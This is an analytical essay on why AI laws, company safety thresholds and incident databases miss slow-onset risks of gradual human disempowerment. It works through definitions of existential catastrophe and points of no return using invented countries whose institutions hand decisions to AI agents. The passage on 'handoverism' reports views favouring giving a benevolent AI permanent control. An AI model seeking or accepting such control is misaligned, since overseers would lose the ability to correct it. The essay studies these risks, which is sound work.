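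Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, independent evaluators who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The department would then have to persuade a federal court. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public (Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

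A slow risk might never pass an imminence test, even without the list of causes. Suppose "imminent" means within ninety days, and influence in country A falls by 0.015 a year. In any ninety-day period it falls by less than 0.004. A severe loss is decades away in the early years, and most of the loss has already happened by the later ones. A severe loss is technically imminent only in the quarter when influence drops below 0.3, and that quarter is hardly worse than the one before.

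Imminence is usually a rough guide to whether action is necessary now. If a dam is about to burst, waiting another week means losing the chance to evacuate, but an engineer who expects trouble in thirty years can wait for more evidence. With slow risks, the last chance to act can come long before the worst harm. In the month before country A's last capable officials retire in year 18, the loss of the remedy is imminent, but a court applying the draft's test would have to look at the severe harm, which is still eight years off.

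Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino compared the power to halt a model to existing powers over urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and argued that it needs protection against abuse. He also conceded that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds, which came from California law. Mowshowitz replies that workplace and chemical dangers are ordinary, whereas some mistakes with AI would be irreversible, and people could permanently lose control of their future.

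Mowshowitz is right that an irreversible mistake justifies earlier action. But a faster power to block models would not help much against gradual disempowerment, because it works on one model at a time. Country A depends on AI in general, and blocking the tax agent's model in year 20 would leave nobody to collect taxes. The draft's rigidity may matter more. Hashim observes that it would override many state laws on frontier AI without ever letting the Commerce Department set its own standard for model safety. If slow harms turned out to be serious, Congress would probably have to pass another law.

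### What incident databases record

Public databases of AI failures have looser entry rules than the laws. The AI Incident Database, built largely from news reports, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The allegation needs no proof, and the harm can be of any size. Editors use a separate category, "issues", for harms that have not yet happened or been detected.

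The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a wider definition of an AI incident in 2024. An incident can be an event, a circumstance or a series of events, and the harms include human rights violations and harm to communities. Under this definition, fifteen years of worsening service at a benefits agency could be a single incident. But the OECD's monitor finds its cases in news coverage, so a slow change that no journalist reports won't appear there.

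A database also has to decide where one incident stops and another starts. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that some kinds were structurally ambiguous, which made them hard to index. They also concluded that some uncertainty in incident reports is unavoidable. Ongoing harms are one source of this uncertainty, because an editor who can date a chatbot's bad answer would still struggle to date the growth of people's dependence on chatbots.

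Some harms exist only in aggregate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million voters use an assistant with a slight political slant, and that it gives each of them a 0.1% chance of changing their vote. On average, 10,000 votes change, which could decide a close election. Nobody can identify those voters, and each answer looks harmless on its own, so there may be nothing to enter in an incident database.

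The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha makes a related argument in *Beyond the individual* (2021). Smuha distinguishes harm to individuals and groups from harm to interests that all of society shares, such as democracy or the rule of law. Legal systems that depend on individuals to complain tend to miss this societal harm, because each person's share of it may be too small or too hard to see. Environmental law once had a similar gap, and Smuha recommends borrowing some of its solutions, including public monitoring.

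### The imaginary country under each trigger

If all these instruments applied to country A throughout its forty years, some harms would be recorded, such as a wrongly refused benefit. The table covers only the loss of influence and epistemic health.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Would country A's decline trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | No, in any year |
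| Draft federal bill | Foreseeable and imminent risk of similar size, from one of three causes | No, in any year |
| EU "serious incident" | Incident or malfunction that causes a listed harm | Probably not, unless the lack of human oversight in year 15 counts |
| EU "systemic risk" | Actual or foreseeable negative effects on society, spreading at scale | Possibly by year 8, when most large firms depend on AI advice |
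| OpenAI, 2025 | Capability that could cause thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Probably not, though the loss may be irremediable from year 18 |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Devastation on a similar scale, caused directly by a model | No, since a rival's model would have had the same effect |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Capability to change beliefs systematically, with severe harm | Possibly by year 15, if a model can shift votes on a large scale |
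| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Perhaps in year 40, as a news story about the failed pension reform |
| OECD definition | Event, circumstance or series of events that leads to a listed harm | Possibly by year 15, if someone puts the record together |

A positive answer under the EU definition would require companies to assess and reduce the risk, whereas an entry in a database would create no obligations for anyone.

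### The case for events

Legislators have good reasons to prefer events. A company has to know what the law requires before a state can fairly punish it, and New York's fines start at $1 million and rise to $3 million for later violations. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as DWT reports. A 72-hour deadline also needs a clear starting point, and no company could identify the moment it learned that a society had become too dependent on its product.

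Events are also easier to prove. Investigators can collect the logs of a cyberattack and trace it to a model, but a country's loss of influence has thousands of contributors, including voters. And a precise test limits what officials can do. A government that could stop any technology that weakened "human influence" could act against a newspaper's software or an opposition party's campaign tools. This might be the best argument for event tests, because an official who abused such a power would reduce the human influence it was meant to protect.

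Event reports can also supply evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench bad policies and acting too late can leave society exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about AI risks, but officials will mostly receive evidence about harms the law already names. A legislator reading California's incident reports in 2040 may learn a lot about cyberattacks but little about who can still run the benefits agency.

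The EU's definition of systemic risk is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a workable law needs an event. It is already in force, covers society as a whole, and gives companies duties before anything goes wrong. But the Act does not state how much harm to society is too much, and under the code each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The risk must also be specific to the most capable models, whereas gradual disempowerment depends on how thousands of firms and ministries use them. Each developer could truthfully report that its own model adds very little. The definition can therefore require companies to look for a slow catastrophe, but it provides no way to establish that one has happened.

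A law can also be fairly precise without referring to an event. California's SB 947, signed on September 30, 2026, prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains. The delegation itself is illegal, whether or not a disaster follows, so the rule directly protects a small piece of human influence. The business group CalChamber complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", but a court can at least investigate whether a person took part in a decision. The rule's weak point is the word "solely", since an employer might comply by having a manager approve whatever the software recommends, much as country A's representatives do in year 30.

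## How large a loss counts as a catastrophe

The EU's AI Act covers harm to society as a whole but does not state how much harm is too much. Philosophers who write about existential catastrophe have tried to set a threshold. They first defined it as extinction, then as the destruction of humanity's potential, and later as the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They argued for each change with an imaginary case in which a dictatorship takes over the world. Such a takeover is sudden, but it raises the same problem as gradual disempowerment, which is how to measure a disaster that leaves people alive.

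### Extinction and lost potential

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, start with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They then imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. The regime, which nobody can escape, lasts for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies.

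In one example, a regime secures its hold on humanity, and thousands of years later an eruption kills everyone. Under the simple definition, the catastrophe is the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord object that the worst of the damage came thousands of years earlier, because once the regime was secure, something was bound to kill everyone eventually. Greaves adds that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, because the universe will run down, so extinction can only be a catastrophe if it comes too early.

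Bostrom's definition fits the first regime better. It includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development, so the takeover itself is the catastrophe. The same is true under Ord's own definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Measuring loss against potential makes the future matter far more than the present. Bostrom observes that the two world wars hardly show up on a graph of world population, and quotes a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys all the history still to come. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on Earth at any time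 for another billion years, there would be at least 10^16 future lives of normal length. Compared with the loss of that many lives, the harm people suffer at the time of a catastrophe is tiny, and a catastrophe could be almost painless at first. The good hospitals in the imaginary country A therefore don't show whether a catastrophe has happened there.

However, Bostrom also requires an existential risk to be "crushing", meaning that it causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, and to affect nearly all future generations. A pensioner in year 40 of country A, who eats well and has no political influence, has in one sense lost a great deal of potential, but it is much less clear that her quality of life has fallen drastically.

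### A regime with a way out

The second regime in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper also controls the earth, but humanity has a slight chance of escaping. Under Bostrom's definition, it is unclear whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe. Excluding it would be strange, since people have the same reasons to avoid this regime as the first one. But if it counts and people do escape, the loss was not permanent, although the definition requires it to be.

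Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where value means whatever we care about.

Suppose a free future is worth 100 units and a future under the regime is worth nothing. Before the takeover, a free future is practically certain, so expected value is 100. The takeover leaves a 10% chance of escape, which lowers expected value to 10. A century later the regime eliminates that chance, and expected value falls to zero. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this single decline as two existential catastrophes, one at each drop. If people had escaped instead, expected value would have risen from 10 to 100. They call such a gain a "eucatastrophe", J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

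The second catastrophe destroys only 10 units, while the first destroyed 90. It still counts because Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare each loss with what was left just before it. Compared with the 100 units at the start, closing the exit destroys only 10%, too little to meet any test that requires the loss of half. So the number of catastrophes depends on the baseline, the earlier state against which people measure a loss.

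Greaves uses a similar case, "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", to argue about what "potential" means. In it, a global dictatorship will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. If potential means the best future still possible, the takeover destroys none of it, because a wonderful future is still possible. Greaves points out that on this reading even extinction might not destroy humanity's potential, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle put everybody back together. The takeover does lower expected value, from 100 to 1 in the invented units above, which fits the judgement that something terrible has happened.

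Potential could also mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this reading too, since many scenarios are catastrophic precisely because people will not follow that course. In year 10, for example, Country A's ministries and firms could take most decisions back if they all acted together. Their potential in this sense is nearly intact, although competition makes it very unlikely that they will do so. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, is just expected value.

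### Judging after the fact or in advance

An existential catastrophe could be defined as an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, or as one that destroys most of its expected value. Greaves thinks either definition is reasonable. A dictatorship that looks permanent but collapses after thirty years is an existential catastrophe only under the second definition. In the escape-hatch case, someone using the first definition can only say that the takeover is 99% likely to be a catastrophe.

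Judging after the fact can also make a small good deed seem to be an existential catastrophe. Suppose you help somebody across the road, which slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born. A century later, one of those people's descendants founds a permanent dictatorship, so your deed has led to the loss of most of the future's value. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but not clearly wrong, since nobody could have known and nobody should spend money on preventing such deeds.

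One way to exclude the good deed is to count only the harm that belongs to the event itself. The Boxing Day tsunami of 2004 was a catastrophe partly because people count the deaths as part of the tsunami. Greaves rejects this rule for existential catastrophes, because nearly all the loss from a takeover or from extinction comes long afterwards. The rule would be even less suitable for slow-onset risks. When the last officials who could run country A without its AI agents retire in year 18, the retirements themselves do almost no harm.

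Greaves therefore prefers to judge in advance, with this inequality:

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

Here V is the value of the future, E(V) is its expected value before the event, C is the event that might be a catastrophe, and X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. The left side is the loss from C, and the bracket on the right is the loss from extinction. C counts as a catastrophe if the loss from it exceeds a fraction α of the loss from extinction. Greaves says that α might be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, because the concept of catastrophe is similarly vague.

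Suppose E(V) is 1,200 units, and human extinction would lower it to 200 because other animals would still exist. Extinction would then be a loss of 1,000 units. An event that lowers E(V) to 600 is a loss of 600 units, or 60% of the loss from extinction, so it is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. Both sides of the inequality are differences, so people don't have to agree on what a value of zero means.

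The inequality makes sense only if extinction would be very bad. Some people think humans do so much harm to other animals that early extinction would be an improvement. For them the bracket is negative, so an event that changes nothing passes the test, since zero is greater than a negative number. Greaves assumes extinction would be enormously bad and says anyone who disagrees will probably need a different benchmark.

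A very large loss can also be temporary. In one of Greaves's cases, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in torment during this century, after which everything returns to normal. The loss could be as large as the loss from extinction. Greaves's preferred definition excludes this case because it also requires the loss to be permanent.

### Why discovering a catastrophe is different

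In the case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But the regime's AI technology has already made its rule permanent, and only the inner circle knows, so people might keep hoping for as long as humanity exists.

Suppose the public thinks the resistance has an even chance of overthrowing a dictatorship. If a free future is worth 100 and a dictatorship is worth 0, the expected value on the public's evidence is 50. Then somebody leaks documents proving that the regime can never fall, and the expected value drops to 0. If the test for an existential catastrophe is how far people's expectations fall when they learn of an event, the leak is one. That seems wrong, because the leak did not make anyone less free.

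Greaves solves this by asking what the leak would cause, instead of what it would be evidence for. If the regime was already permanent, the leak would not change that, and if it was weak, the documents would be misleading and it would still be weak. The expected value therefore stays at 50, and the leak is only evidence of a catastrophe. Greaves takes this method, called counterfactual imaging, from decision theory, where philosophers use it to separate what an action causes from what it indicates. Similarly, cancelling a biopsy would not remove the tumour it would have revealed.

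She concedes that the mistake might do little practical harm, because nobody could make the bad news less likely without also becoming less likely to hear good news. But it can shift the date assigned to a slow catastrophe by decades. In country A, the failed pension reform of year 40 is the equivalent of the leak.

The calculation should still include any effects of the discovery itself. The voters of country A might respond to the failed reform by giving up on politics, which would worsen their prospects, or by starting to train officials again, which might improve them.

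### A decline of three percent a year

To apply the inequality, someone has to choose an event C. With a slow decline, that choice can determine whether the loss counts as a catastrophe. The loss is negligible if C is one procurement contract, but it may be enormous if C is everything that happened over forty years.

Greaves also considers a definition that needs only two dates, t1 and a later t2. An existential catastrophe happens between them if expected value falls by more than a fraction α of what was at stake at t1. The probabilities are objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone believes, such as a fair coin's even chance of landing heads. Greaves mildly prefers the version based on evidence, because it is unclear whether the relevant chances should come from psychology, social science or some other level of description. But the version with two dates seems better suited to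 slow-onset risks, because it doesn't require identifying an event.

Suppose every country follows the same path as country A, and each year's decisions reduce the expected value of humanity's future by 3%. For simplicity, assume that immediate extinction would leave a value of zero. After n years, the fraction of the original value that remains is 0.97^n.

No single year looks catastrophic, but half of the value is gone after about 23 years, and 90% after about 76. In year 40, when the pension reform fails, about 30% is left. The loss by then is an existential catastrophe if α is 50%, but not if α is 90%. The choice between these two reasonable values moves the date of the catastrophe by more than fifty years.

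The result changes if people reset the baseline every decade, as a new generation might by treating the world it grew up in as normal. Each decade then begins at 100% and ends at about 74%, a loss of roughly 26%, so a test that requires a 50% loss is never met. After eight decades, people have lost 91% of the original value, yet a reviewer could have correctly reported each decade that the latest loss was well below the limit.

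Resetting the baseline made one decline count as two catastrophes in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's case, but here, where each loss is small, it makes an equally complete decline count as none. The definition therefore needs to measure losses against a fixed baseline, so that small ones add up.

The loss threshold also needs a stated time window. Without an end date, even a decline of 0.1% a year from a fixed baseline becomes an existential catastrophe after almost 700 years, which is too far off to guide anyone's decisions. If the window is too short, only rapid declines count. The table gives the approximate steady rate of decline that would produce an existential catastrophe within windows of different lengths.

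| Time between the two dates | Annual decline needed if α is 50% | Annual decline needed if α is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.7% | 20.6% |
| 25 years | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| 40 years | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| 100 years | 0.7% | 2.3% |

A decline of 3% a year passes the 50% test in the three longer windows, but the 90% test only in the hundred-year window. Someone who says that AI could cause an existential catastrophe "this century" has chosen a window, but usually not a value for α.

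The starting date is hard to choose because expected value already includes whatever is likely to happen later. Suppose that in year 0 there is a 90% chance that people will lose their influence and the future will be worth nothing. If a good future is worth 100 units, expected value in year 0 is only 10, so at most 10 units can be lost as people hand one task after another to AI. A baseline set in year 0 would miss most of the loss, which happened earlier, when competition or bad policy made the decline so likely.

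Evidence-based definitions have a similar difficulty. Greaves imagines that a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and that everyone has known this since. Given the evidence available in 2023, the dictatorship no longer lowers expected value, because people have already taken it into account. One answer is that it was a catastrophe given the evidence available before it began. For AI, this suggests setting the baseline before people could confidently predict the decline, which probably means before most of the delegation has happened.

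### Whether losing influence is itself the harm

Two people can agree on α, the baseline and the window but still disagree about country A, because nothing so far specifies what V includes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord deliberately leave that open. If V includes only how well lives go, people could lose all their influence without any loss in V. Greaves goes further, saying in a footnote that even if an AI without feelings took over and humanity died out, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided that the AI created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

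The best argument for counting only the resulting future is that influence is valuable for what people do with it. Voters want a say in the health service largely because they want it to cure them. If an AI could run the service well enough to save the lives of thousands more children, someone who insisted on human control would have to explain to those children's parents why voting mattered more. The writer Scott Alexander, quoted at length in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's if people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it wanted what is good for them.

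People who care only about outcomes still have reason to fear losing influence. Dickens argues in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (2026) that freedom protects welfare because free people are reasonably good at improving their own lives. At present, the most powerful person in the world has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could change that, and people would then keep their liberties only as long as whoever controlled it allowed.

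The calculation can include this risk. Suppose a future under human control has an expected value of 60 units, rule by a benevolent AI is worth 100, and rule by a bad one is worth nothing, the same as extinction. If p is the probability that the AI is benevolent, a permanent handover has an expected value of 100p, which is better than human control if p is above 60%. The handover is an existential catastrophe under the 50% test only if p is below 30%, and under the 90% test only if p is below 6%. Someone who puts p at 40% should therefore oppose the handover, but could not call it an existential catastrophe by either test.

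Others think that losing control is bad even if the AI really is benevolent. Teslo describes a future in which people are kept comfortable but no longer decide their civilisation's direction, and thinks this sounds closer to dystopia than utopia. She asks when most of humanity would have agreed to such a future, what democracy would mean in it, and how people would remain useful to one another.

*Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) makes an argument that does not rank freedom above welfare. Zhou holds that every person, group and AI is a coalition of wills that struggle for control, and that no settlement lets all of them win. A permanent settlement therefore creates permanent losers, who are right to reject their disempowerment. If Zhou is correct, "benevolent" has no fixed meaning for an AI that rules everyone, because there is no neutral position from which to decide whose good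 it should serve, and people need influence to keep that question open.

This is a strong argument against giving anyone permanent authority, but a weaker argument that outcomes cannot be compared at all, because people who disagree about almost everything still want their children to survive.

A compromise is to give influence a weight within V. Suppose someone thinks that influence makes up 30% of the future's value. If people lose it permanently and nothing else changes, the loss is 30%. If the AI also improves everything else by a fifth, the other 70% rises to 84% of the original value, and the total loss is only 16%. Neither loss meets the 50% test. Someone would have to think influence makes up more than half of the future's value to call its loss an existential catastrophe in itself. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to be served worse, so their conclusion need not depend on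 influence alone. Zhou would presumably reject the calculation, because it requires a single V for everybody.

By late 2026 this had become a public dispute about "handoverism". In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports this, and says the general public strongly opposes it. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has rejected the idea. Williams doubts his denial, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Mowshowitz objects that the companies have no better plan, and says the only acceptable alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

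Alexander's handover happens only after people have checked the AI that will rule them. Country A's ministries check whether each agent cuts costs or collects taxes correctly, but not whether the agents together would govern well if no one could overrule them. So even someone who would welcome rule by a benevolent AI could expect country A's path to destroy most of the future's value.

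## The point of no return

Greaves's test requires estimating the value of the whole future. Another proposal is to date the catastrophe from when people lose the capacity to correct course, meaning the ability to notice that things are going wrong, agree on a remedy and carry it out. This point of no return is the last time at which given actors, with given means, could still have prevented the outcome.

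### Too late before anything happens

Kokotajlo proposed this idea in 2020 as advice about planning. Someone who expects an AI takeover in fifteen years might spend six of them on a doctorate before starting work on AI safety. That plan fails if people lose the ability to prevent the takeover in year five, even though the takeover itself is still ten years away.

Two of Kokotajlo's three examples are slow. In one, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that nobody can win the political fight to restrain them. In another, AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that governments can't be persuaded to take the risk seriously. In the third, which is faster, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe and rivals will soon release their own. Kokotajlo also allows that people might lose their influence over several years,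 and that this may already have begun.

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* offers an explanation of why people might fail to stop something that is obviously getting worse. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens people's capacity to resist it. A criminal gang taking over a city intimidates witnesses, corrupts the police and builds a reputation that silences its opponents, and each success makes the next one easier. HIV similarly weakens the immune system that would otherwise fight it.

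The essay divides the capacity to respond into three parts, and the imaginary country A loses each at a different time. Coordination is lost by year 8, when no company acting alone can afford to overrule its AI. Reasoning is failing at the benefits agency by year 15, and implementation is lost in year 18, when the last capable officials retire. A remedy needs all three, so an average would be misleading. A country that scored 90, 80 and 10 would average 60 but still be unable to act.

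At some point in a spiral, people pass a critical threshold and can no longer regain control without outside help. According to the essay, this typically happens well before they are at their weakest. A cult member may become too isolated to leave long before losing everything, and a country at war may lose the factories it needs to make weapons while its army is still fighting. One spiral can have several thresholds. In a pandemic, people might first lose the chance to contain the disease, then suffer a permanent setback to industry, and later lose key institutions.

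The claim that most existential risks work this way is less secure, and the essay admits it has no "tight argument" for it. The reasoning is that humanity currently has a fair amount of control over its surroundings, so a terrible outcome that nobody wanted probably involves losing some of that control along the way. But most of the examples are cases where the defences failed. Immune systems defeat most infections and often end up better prepared, and Jedlička's point about counter-movements applies here too. It does seem right that humanity would be in a worse position than a city or a cult member once a spiral had gone too far, because there is nobody outside to help.

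### A model of falling capacity

A second imaginary country, B, shows how early the threshold can come. Its capacity to correct course starts at 100 and falls by 4 points a year, so that after t years

C(t) = 100 − 4t

The only remedy is a reform that takes five years and, if it works, stops the decline for good. Capacity must still be at least 40 when the reform takes effect, because somebody has to run the new arrangements. Capacity falls to 40 in year 15, so the government has to start by year 10. Capacity doesn't fall to 20, the level the country has agreed to call severe, until year 20.

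In year 10 capacity is still 60, three times the severe level. A visitor would find competent ministries and a lively parliament, and might reasonably think there was plenty of time. If N is the capacity that the reform needs, r the yearly loss and d the number of years the reform takes, the last starting date is

(100 − N) / r − d

The last date for starting a reform can come after the loss becomes severe. If the government could complete a reform overnight with a capacity of only 15, it could wait until a little after year 21, when the loss would already be severe. The ten-year gap in country B exists because the reform is slow and requires more capacity than people have left when the loss becomes severe.

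A straight line also leaves out the feedback that defines a spiral. Suppose country B has lost 4 points at the start and its total loss grows by 20% a year. The loss reaches 60 points just before year 15, so the last starting date is still about year 10. But capacity at that date is higher, at 76, and it falls to the severe level in year 16. This feedback makes the country look healthier at its deadline and leaves it less time afterwards to discover the mistake.

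### The viability kernel

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed viability theory to study how to keep a changing system within acceptable limits. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, set out its main definitions. The system's state x changes according to

dx/dt = f(x, u)

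where u is whatever people can control, such as a harvest quota or a tax. Y is the set of acceptable states, for example those above some floor. The viability kernel of Y is the set of starting states from which at least one permitted policy keeps the system inside Y forever:

Viab(Y) = {x₀ in Y : some permitted policy gives x(t) in Y for all t ≥ 0}

A related idea is the capture basin of a target, which is the set of states from which some policy reaches the target in finite time.

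In country B the floor is 20. Before the reform begins, the viability kernel contains only states with a capacity of at least 60, because the country will lose 20 points during the five-year reform and must have 40 left at the end. With k years of the reform left, it needs at least 40 + 4k points. A country with 59 points and no reform under way has already left the kernel, even though it will stay above the floor for almost ten years.

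The kernel is a set of states, so dating the point of no return requires specifying the path the system is on. The states in the kernel also depend on which policies are permitted.

### Being unable to avoid harm and being unable to recover

Once people leave the kernel, they can no longer avoid crossing the floor, but they may still be able to get back later. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes cases where they can return from cases where they can't by picturing humanity in a boat on a river that runs through sunny and dark country. The sunny parts are acceptable states, and the current is what happens by default. People can row against the current where it is slow enough.

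Heitzig and colleagues use the term "shelters" for the safest states, where a system stays in a desirable condition even if nobody manages it. They also sort all possible states into five regions, according to what management can still achieve.

| Region | What people can still achieve |
|---|---|
| Upstream | Reach a shelter, though perhaps only by passing through the dark |
| Downstream | Reach a place where they can stay in the sun by rowing forever, but never a shelter |
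| Eddies | Return to the sun again and again, but never stay there |
| Abysses | Perhaps some more time in the sun, before an unavoidable and permanent end in the dark |
| Trenches | No return to the sun at all |

The viability kernel roughly corresponds to the parts of the first two regions where people can stay in the sun from now on. Some upstream and downstream states outside the kernel still allow a lasting recovery after a bad period. So there is one point of no return after which people can't prevent a severe loss, and another after which they can't permanently undo it. Country B passes both at once, because it has only one remedy. Below 60 points without a reform it is in an abyss, and below 20 it is in a trench.

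One example in the same paper resembles the adoption of AI. Two technologies, one dirty and one clean, make the same product, and each becomes cheaper as people make more with it. Without intervention, the technology with the head start takes over and the other dies out. A subsidy that halves the clean technology's cost factor can reverse this result, but only if the dirty technology's lead is small enough. Some states are already in an abyss even though use of the dirty technology is still below the agreed limit. Human work and AI work may compete in a similar way, since both improve with practice. If so, a ministry that still does most of its work with human staff might already be unable to keep them with any subsidy it could afford.

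Losing the ability to steer the future is not enough for a catastrophe, because people could lose it in a situation that would stay good without their control. Someone who welcomes rule by a benevolent AI is in effect claiming that it would be such a situation. If that were wrong, people who had given up control would have no remedy.

Keeping control also has drawbacks. Heitzig and colleagues describe a "lake dilemma", in which people can stay in the sun only by rowing continually, and can reach a shelter only by crossing the dark. Country A might face this in year 10. It could keep supervising its agents indefinitely, or return some agencies to human control and accept several years of worse service while the staff learned. Kittel and colleagues add a harsher version in which, because of the current, people must choose by a fixed deadline.

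### A computed deadline for the climate

Climate researchers have calculated dates for a point of no return. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the first year in which it would be too late for governments to start cutting emissions and still keep warming in 2100 below a target with a chosen probability.

The model is fairly simple, includes random variation, and was fitted to the results of a large collection of full climate models. Without new policy, emissions grow by 1% a year. Once a policy starts, the share of renewable energy rises steadily from 14% to 100%, which takes 43 years at two percentage points a year and about 17 years at five. The most extreme policy stops all fossil emissions immediately. Some versions also include strong removal of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century.

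These are the dates for a 67% chance of meeting each target:

| Rise in renewable share | 2 °C | 2 °C with removal | 1.5 °C | 1.5 °C with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 2035 | 2042 | 2018 | 2026 |
| 5 points a year | 2045 | 2052 | 2027 | 2036 |
| To 100% at once | 2051 | 2058 | 2034 | 2042 |

The date depends on the speed of the policy, much as it does in country B. Even the slowest policy was ambitious, since the renewable share had risen by less than half a percentage point in the ten years to 2015. The date also depends on how much risk governments accept. With the slowest policy and no carbon dioxide removal, they had to start before 2022 for a 95% chance of staying below 2 °C, but had until 2040 for a 50% chance.

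The model defines success by the temperature in 2100, so it permits a temporary overshoot, and it represents gases other than carbon dioxide only by scaling up the effect of carbon dioxide. Aengenheyster and colleagues say their dates may therefore be slightly optimistic. Changing most of the parameters they report by 10% moved the date by four years or less, but the same change to the scaling factor moved it by up to eight. Measuring warming from the eighteenth century, when the world was slightly cooler, instead of from 1861–1880 also brings one of the 1.5 °C dates forward from 2022 to 2016.

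People can still limit warming after missing a temperature target, and 2.1 °C of warming is better than 3 °C. The Breakthrough Institute's *There Is No Climate Tipping Point* warns that talk of an imminent point of no return encourages fatalism and emergency measures in place of long-term planning. The article says humanity "will always have chief agency over the climate".

That is a good reason to name the target when giving a climate deadline. It is less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, in which people are losing the agency they would need to try again. A government that misses its emissions target in 2035 can try for a slightly higher one in 2036 with much the same civil service, but Country B's government has less capacity for each new attempt.

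### Which interventions count

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, a critic objected that a point of no return is a feature of somebody's plan and not of the world. The critic's example is a ball falling towards a net. If the net can stop the ball at speeds of up to 19.6 metres per second, the point of no return comes two seconds after the drop, ignoring air resistance. If the net can stop it at twice that speed, the point of no return comes after four seconds. It would make no sense to use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because it depends on the net's strength.

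The critic also doubted that anyone could find a single date in something as complicated as human influence. In the critic's view, someone who is pessimistic about AI should think most of the chance to prevent disaster has already been lost. Some of it was lost when OpenAI was founded, some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't set aside his other work to focus on the problem, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

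The first objection holds for Country B. If the government finds a way to complete its reform in two years instead of five, the last starting date moves from year 10 to year 13, even though the decline itself is unchanged. A holding measure can also move the date back. If the government could halve the yearly loss at any moment, it could wait until halfway through year 12, then halve the loss and start the five-year reform immediately. Capacity would fall from 50 to 40 during the reform.

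A date can depend on the available means and still be a matter of fact. A car's stopping distance depends on its brakes, but a driver can still be fatally wrong about it. Once somebody has specified the reform, the facts about country B put the date at year 10, whatever its ministers believe. Calculating a date for each option also avoids having to choose one as the standard. The faster reform gives country B three more years, and the government can ask whether that justifies choosing it.

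Kokotajlo accepted most of the criticism, but replied that the post had already defined the point of no return relative to a "we", a group that has some influence now and could lose it. Kokotajlo also answered the complaint that most of the loss was in the past, saying that the definition rules this out. It measures loss against the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when most of that influence is gone.

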